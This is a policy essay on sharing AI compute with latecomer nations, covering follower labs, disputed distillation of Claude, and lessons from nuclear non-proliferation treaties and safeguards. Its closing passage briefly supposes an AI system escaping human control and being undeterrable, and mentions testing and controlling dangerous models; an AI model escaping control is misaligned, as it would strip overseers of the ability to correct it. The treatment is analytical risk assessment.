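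Some followers have nearly matched earlier leading models with far less training compute. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148 on the index, compared with 150 for GPT-5 from the previous August. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about one eleventh as many operations to train its model, although Epoch's estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. The American model Grok 4 scored 147, but training it may have taken more than seven times as many operations as training GPT-5. Compute for the final training run therefore does not determine rank by itself.

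Following the frontier seems to cost much less than leading it. Z.ai, whose GLM-5.3 is the cybersecurity model just mentioned, reported spending $216 million on research compute in the year to mid-2025, about 4 percent of OpenAI's total for 2024. A government that could afford $1.4 billion a year for one unit of compute could fund that several times over. It would still need researchers as good as Z.ai's, who work in a country with many other AI companies.

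The lag also rises and falls in a cycle that the average doesn't show. SemiAnalysis, an analyst newsletter, argues that a leading laboratory jumps ahead with each major advance, such as models that reason step by step, and that others then work out how it was done and close the gap. A latecomer might look almost level with the leader just before an advance and far behind just after it.

For many uses the lag hardly matters. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported in July that open-weight Chinese models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among hundreds of models. OpenRouter is not typical of the market, since most Claude users, for example, probably get it elsewhere. But its customers evidently do a lot of work with models that are not the best available, and a ministry or hospital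 in a latecomer nation could do the same.

### The dispute over distillation

Some followers may be keeping up through distillation, which means training their own models on answers collected from the leaders' stronger models. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. It said MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges.

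Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether a laboratory with a tenth of the leaders' compute could make up the difference through distillation. MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words, while about 4 billion can be enough to transfer much of a model's reasoning ability. DeepSeek's R1 model scored 80 percent on a mathematics competition, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 73 percent and one with 1.5 billion scored only 29 percent. Distilled models may also do better on well-known tests than in ordinary use. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can make up for a severalfold gap in compute, but probably not a tenfold one.

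The followers' accounts provide little evidence either way. A company that copies needs fewer experiments, so it should spend a larger share of its research compute on final training runs. Denain and Wu find that MiniMax spent about 23 percent on these runs, compared with 10 percent at OpenAI, which fits the accusation of copying. Without its Hailuo video models, however, MiniMax's share is about 12 percent, roughly the same as Z.ai's.

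If followers do depend on distillation, leading developers could hold them back by offering their strongest models only to selected customers. The number of developers near the frontier would then depend partly on who gets access. Hosted models could help latecomers train competitors even without giving them chips or weights, so leading developers would have a reason to make access conditional on a promise not to build competing models, as Dennis and colleagues feared. If followers mostly rely on their own research, such restrictions would deprive latecomers of useful services and do little to limit the number of frontier developers.

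### Which kinds of sharing add developers

The table ranks five kinds of sharing by how many new frontier developers each would create, from fewest to most. The numbers are rough judgements for the next few years.

| What a treaty shares | New frontier developers it could plausibly add |
|---|---|
| Compute to run finished models | None |
| Open weights | None directly |
| Compute to train small models | None at first, perhaps one or two later |
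| Compute for regional pools | One to four |
| Chips without restrictions | Several, mostly in countries that already have strong AI companies |

Open weights spread existing capabilities further than anything else in the table, but someone who downloads a model does not gain the compute or expertise to train its successor. Open weights most help companies that already have both. Training small models builds expertise, and a country whose engineers had done it for five years could reach the frontier faster if it later got more chips. A treaty could allow small-model training while limiting the size of training runs.

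Regional pools could add developers by combining small shares. If compute were divided by population, the African Union's members would have about 19 of the 100 units, South-East Asia and Latin America about 8 each, and the European Union 5. Only the African pool would qualify at a threshold of 10 units, but all four would qualify at 5. The African pool would have the largest share but also the most trouble paying for it. Each pool's members would need to agree on where to put the data centres, who may use them and what to train, so some pools might only serve finished models.

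Unrestricted chips come last because several companies are already close to the frontier and short of compute. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimated that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai could all use these chips, so one change in American export policy might add more frontier developers than a treaty that gave a unit each to thirty poorer countries. The effect would be smaller if the Chinese government or the market concentrated the chips in one company.

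Three kinds of data could change this ranking. The first is the full research budgets of more developers, since estimates of the cost of following the frontier are based on a handful of companies. Stock-market listings have been the best source so far. The second is how the open-weight lag changes when leading developers withhold their strongest models, because a sudden increase would suggest that followers depend on distillation. The third is how countries use the chips they receive. Cloud companies' records from the first few recipients would show whether national compute mostly goes to serving hospitals and businesses or to building a rival at the frontier.

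## What the nuclear record shows

Governments have tried to share a technology with most of the world while confining its most dangerous use to a few countries. Since the 1950s, the leading nuclear states have helped others build reactors and train physicists, on the understanding that the recipients would not build bombs. Political scientists have counted how many recipients later sought weapons.

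### The bargain of 1968

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their civil nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology and called on capable countries to help them develop it. Under Article VI, all members, including the five that kept their weapons, promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

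That last promise had no deadline and no penalty. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but mostly because the United States and Russia made separate agreements with each other. The last of these, New START, expired in February 2026, and the Quincy Institute, an American think tank, saw no replacements coming. If the leading AI states promised only to negotiate about smaller training runs, latecomers would have just as little to enforce.

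Non-proliferation, the other half of the bargain, has held up better. In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. Today nine countries have them: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. *The IAEA Solution* estimates that about 40 countries are capable of building them. South Africa built a few bombs and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory.

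It is hard to say how much of this the treaty achieved. *The IAEA Solution* credits civil nuclear aid with helping to persuade Egypt and Ukraine, but also mentions the allies that the United States protected with its own nuclear weapons. Historians in a forum published by H-Diplo/ISSF (2015) reject the claim that the treaty alone kept the number of nuclear states in single digits. They describe the United States and the Soviet Union colluding to stop the spread, and not for noble reasons. Kennedy's forecast may also have helped to prevent what it predicted by frightening governments into acting.

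A treaty that offered countries access to compute in exchange for giving up frontier development would therefore copy only part of what worked with nuclear weapons. It would also need security guarantees for countries that did so, and joint pressure from the United States and China on those that refused.

### Does civil help spread weapons?

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) analyses more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced a security threat. This was true even of seemingly harmless help, such as training scientists. Fuhrmann argues that countries that have learned nuclear engineering for peaceful reasons are tempted to build a bomb when they later feel threatened, because they can do it more cheaply. India, one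 of his case studies, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

Other researchers found similar patterns. Brown and Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) linked the IAEA's technical aid for the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes making and reprocessing fuel, to weapons programmes. Matthew Kroenig traced the danger more narrowly to transfers of bomb designs or of the technology for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium. He and three colleagues replied to Fuhrmann in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010).

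Such findings are hard to interpret, mainly because a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to seek civil nuclear aid. Suppose 10 of 100 countries want nuclear weapons, and half of those 10 will start a weapons programme whether or not they receive aid. Eight of the 10 obtain civil aid, as do 45 of the other 90. Four of the 53 aided countries then start programmes (7.5 percent), compared with one of the 47 unaided countries (2.1 percent). Aid seems to more than triple the risk, although it has no effect in this example.

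In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) tried to reduce this problem by comparing each country's reactors in one year with its weapons activity in the next. The yearly figures below cover 1954 to 2000, and the last row covers 1954 to the time of writing.

| | With a nuclear energy programme | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme, counting only working power reactors | 0.17% | 0.25% |
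| The same, also counting reactors under construction | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Weapons programmes that produced a bomb | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |

The second row implies only about four weapons programmes begun by countries with reactors built or under way. The difference also shrinks once Miller controls for wealth and industrial capacity. Countries with an energy programme then have 40 percent higher odds of starting a weapons programme in a given year, but this difference is not statistically significant. If the risk without reactors is 0.2 percent a year, an increase of that size would raise the chance over twenty years from about 4 percent to a little over 5. Industrial capacity multiplies the odds by about seven.

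Miller acknowledges that weapons programmes are too rare for these tests to have much statistical power. The last row also depends on how North Korea is classified. North Korea briefly had power reactors under construction before it acquired a bomb, and if that counts as an energy programme, the success rates become 5 of 10 for countries with an energy programme and 2 of 7 for those without.

Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right, because they measure different things. Fuhrmann counts agreements of many kinds, and more than twenty of the countries in the data signed agreements about nuclear power without starting to build a power reactor. Miller counts power reactors and leaves out research reactors, including the kind that supplied India's plutonium. Training and research equipment may therefore increase the risk even if running nuclear power plants adds little.

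Hymans (2011) argues that civil nuclear cooperation may often hamper a developing country's ability to build weapons. Hardware is of limited use to a government that cannot keep and manage its scientists, and foreign training makes it easier for them to leave.

### Why power reactors may restrain their owners

Miller suggests two reasons why nuclear energy has not led to more weapons. The first is scrutiny. A country that builds power reactors buys equipment from foreign companies, employs scientists whom intelligence agencies can watch, and usually accepts inspections. In the 1970s, Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan each tried to import technology for making bomb material, citing their energy programmes. In each case, the United States at least partly blocked the sales or tightened the conditions.

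Countries without a nuclear energy programme sometimes found it easier to hide weapons work. Israel secretly built a reactor with French help. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq acquired enrichment technology largely unnoticed. In 1983, the CIA reported no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq. It assumed that such a programme would need a large foreign reactor, preferably a power reactor.

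The second reason is dependence on foreign fuel. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. A country caught seeking a bomb could lose its fuel supply and therefore part of its electricity.

Hosted AI models would make latecomers visible and dependent in much the same way, but latecomers want protection against being cut off. A treaty could end their dependence by giving them chips and models that nobody could disable, but the nuclear evidence suggests that this would also remove one of the restraints on using those chips for something forbidden.

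### Would more nuclear states be safer?

In 1981 the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that a gradual spread of nuclear weapons could make war less likely. An attacker can't be sure of destroying all of an enemy's bombs, and a few surviving bombs could ruin the attacker's own cities, so even an aggressive leader has good reason to be careful. Scott Sagan, who debated Waltz in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), replied that the organisations controlling the weapons make mistakes. Military officers follow routines that don't fit the situation, conceal errors and sometimes favour striking first. Sagan expected these problems to be worse in new nuclear states with weak civilian control.

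India and Pakistan fought a war in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, a year after both tested nuclear weapons, and exchanged air strikes in 2019 and 2025. Waltz's supporters can point out that none of these clashes became a full-scale war. Sagan's can reply that nuclear weapons did not prevent them and may have encouraged Pakistan to take the risk at Kargil.

The record on accidents supports Sagan. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist. In 2007 an American bomber carried six nuclear-armed missiles across the United States without its crew knowing. In 2022 India accidentally launched an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. None of these errors led to an explosion, but the first two happened to the countries with the most experience of handling nuclear weapons.

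The absence of nuclear war is weaker evidence for Waltz than it seems. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, ask how much of it is due to policy and how much to chance. At least two states have had nuclear weapons since 1949. If the chance of nuclear war between such states had been 1 percent a year, the world would have had a 46 percent chance of avoiding one for the next 77 years. At 2 percent a year, the chance would still have been 21 percent, so the record cannot rule out a yearly risk that most people would consider intolerable.

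Waltz's argument also barely covers the period before a new nuclear state has a usable weapon. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* covers more than ten military strikes on nuclear programmes, many of them on officially peaceful facilities open to inspectors. In June 2025, Israel and the United States attacked Iran over its nuclear programme, carrying out what Harvard's Belfer Center (2025) describes as long-standing threats. Force may also strengthen a country's wish for a bomb. Von Hippel and Mousavian (2026), in *Taking a sledgehammer to the nuclear nonproliferation regime*, argue that any country threatened as President Trump threatened Iran in April 2026 would want its own deterrent.

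Chevreuil (2026) describes a revived American debate about "friendly proliferation", the idea that it might be beneficial for allies to have nuclear weapons. As a candidate in 2016, Trump suggested this about Japan and South Korea, though he also worried about the spread of nuclear weapons. According to *Non-Proliferation in an Age of Nuclear Weapons*, politicians in South Korea, Türkiye, Saudi Arabia, Poland, Germany and Ukraine have said more or less openly that nuclear weapons could improve their countries' security. However, Miller (2024) reviews warnings about proliferation and concludes that analysts have partly overestimated how fast the weapons will spread.

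### Stopping just short

A country can also acquire most of what it needs for a weapon and then stop. In *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, Levite and Dalton quote former US energy secretary Ernest Moniz, who called Iran a "threshold state" because it had the capabilities but not the bomb. Iran had enriched uranium to 60 percent, while most power reactors need only 3 to 5 percent and weapons typically use 90 percent.

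In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, Fuhrmann (2026) revisits an earlier argument that a country can gain some of the benefits of nuclear deterrence without building a weapon. Iran did gain bargaining power, which it used in 2015 to get relief from sanctions in exchange for limits on enrichment. But the United States left that agreement in 2018, and Iran's remaining capability did not protect it from attack in 2025.

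A latecomer that kept the engineers and data centres needed to start a frontier programme would be a threshold state for AI. It would gain bargaining power but risk being attacked, since its rivals might not believe it had stopped, and a large data centre is easier to bomb than an enrichment plant under a mountain.

### The plan for international ownership

The most ambitious attempt to avoid a nuclear race came in March 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, produced by an American government committee, said that nuclear weapons and nuclear power needed the same industry and technology, and that inspectors were unlikely to stop rival states from diverting material to weapons if each ran its own plants. It therefore proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and dangerous facilities. The authority would spread the facilities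 among countries so that a government that seized those on its territory would gain no decisive advantage.

Bernard Baruch presented a modified plan to the United Nations that June. He added automatic punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs, but only after the control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted nuclear weapons banned and existing ones destroyed before controls were set up. A United Nations commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

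Better terms might not have saved the plan, because Stalin was already determined to have a bomb. Still, the dispute over who would disarm first is likely to recur in any treaty that replaces national AI projects with a jointly owned one. The United States and China might resolve it more easily, since both have frontier developers and could reduce their training runs in matching steps. A latecomer could not do this because it has no training runs to reduce.

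Governments settled for less in the following decade. States kept their own nuclear plants, and the IAEA, founded in 1957, checked what happened to the material under a system known as safeguards. According to *Cooperative Oversight of Dangerous Technologies*, there is no acceptable substitute for safeguards short of international ownership, which the Baruch Plan had proposed. Safeguards have detected some violations and missed others, including most of Iraq's secret enrichment work in the 1980s. A treaty that left data centres under national control would probably have a similar record, and missing a single AI project might matter more than missing a nuclear one.

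### Helping a rival avoid accidents

Rivals that will not share ownership may still help one another prevent disasters. Jeffrey Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) argues that the success of this help depends partly on how complicated the safety technology is. If a rival needs only the basic idea, a government can explain it. More complex technology requires experts from both sides to work together for a long time, which exposes secrets and requires trust.

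The United States has shared some nuclear security measures with other nuclear states and withheld others. In the early 1960s, American officials let the Soviet Union know about permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without a code. The Soviet Union could act on the idea without seeing an American design. Later locks were built much more deeply into the weapons, so explaining them could reveal how the weapons worked, and in the 1990s the United States declined to share them with China. In the same decade, American and Russian laboratories worked together to secure nuclear material, after their scientists got to know one another through visits and joint experiments. After 2001, Pakistan accepted American equipment and training for guarding its weapons but kept the Americans away from the weapons.

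Frontier developers could similarly publish a test for dangerous behaviour or describe how they investigate a suspicious model. A method for making a model controllable might be harder to share, because it may be part of how the developer trains the model, and teaching it could also make a rival's models more capable. If Ding is right, governments that want to share such methods in an emergency should have their researchers working together years beforehand.

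### Where chips differ from uranium

The nuclear analogy is closest for hardware. Advanced chips, like reactor fuel, come from a few suppliers, and a frontier data centre is large enough for inspectors to find. But it is easier to limit and verify how nuclear technology is used. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, which reveals a lot about what the country could do with it. Suppliers can also offer reactors while withholding the technology for making fuel. *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* (Cleary, 2012) reviews the history of this approach. The same chip, however, can run a hospital's software or help train a frontier model, and an inspector would need to know what it was computing to tell the difference.

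The nuclear analogy fits AI models less well. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, and inspectors can check whether any is missing. Unlike a stolen bomb, stolen model weights can be copied, and a government can run as many copies as its chips allow. A supplier can cut off reactor fuel, and the remaining stock eventually runs out, but downloaded weights work indefinitely. A single leak can therefore permanently defeat controls on a finished model, which is usually not true of nuclear controls.

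Governments also built the first bombs, whereas private companies lead in AI. States can still regulate companies, as they did in the nuclear industry. In 1978 the United States began requiring buyers of its nuclear exports to accept safeguards at all their nuclear facilities, and in 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which includes the other main exporting countries, adopted the same rule. But those rules restrained companies that sold equipment for peaceful use and could still make money while obeying them. A cap on frontier training would restrict the main product of some of the world's most valuable companies.

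A country would also give up more by abstaining from frontier AI than by abstaining from nuclear weapons. *The IAEA Solution* observes that a country gains little from almost building a nuclear weapon, while each advance in AI has immediate uses. Nuclear weapons would not have made most NPT members richer, but a latecomer that gave up frontier training might lose an industry. It would therefore need larger benefits in return than the help with reactors and medical isotopes that came with the NPT.

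Waltz's case for more nuclear states depends on deterrence, which works because a government can decide not to attack. Deterrence may also apply to some dangers from AI, since a state that wanted to use advanced systems to conquer others might hesitate if its rivals could retaliate with their own. It is less useful against loss of control, which nobody chooses. The developer responsible would probably be among the victims, so a threat of punishment would add little to the reasons it already has to be careful, and a system that had escaped control might not be deterred at all. Sagan's concern about accidents in complicated organisations applies to AI much more directly.
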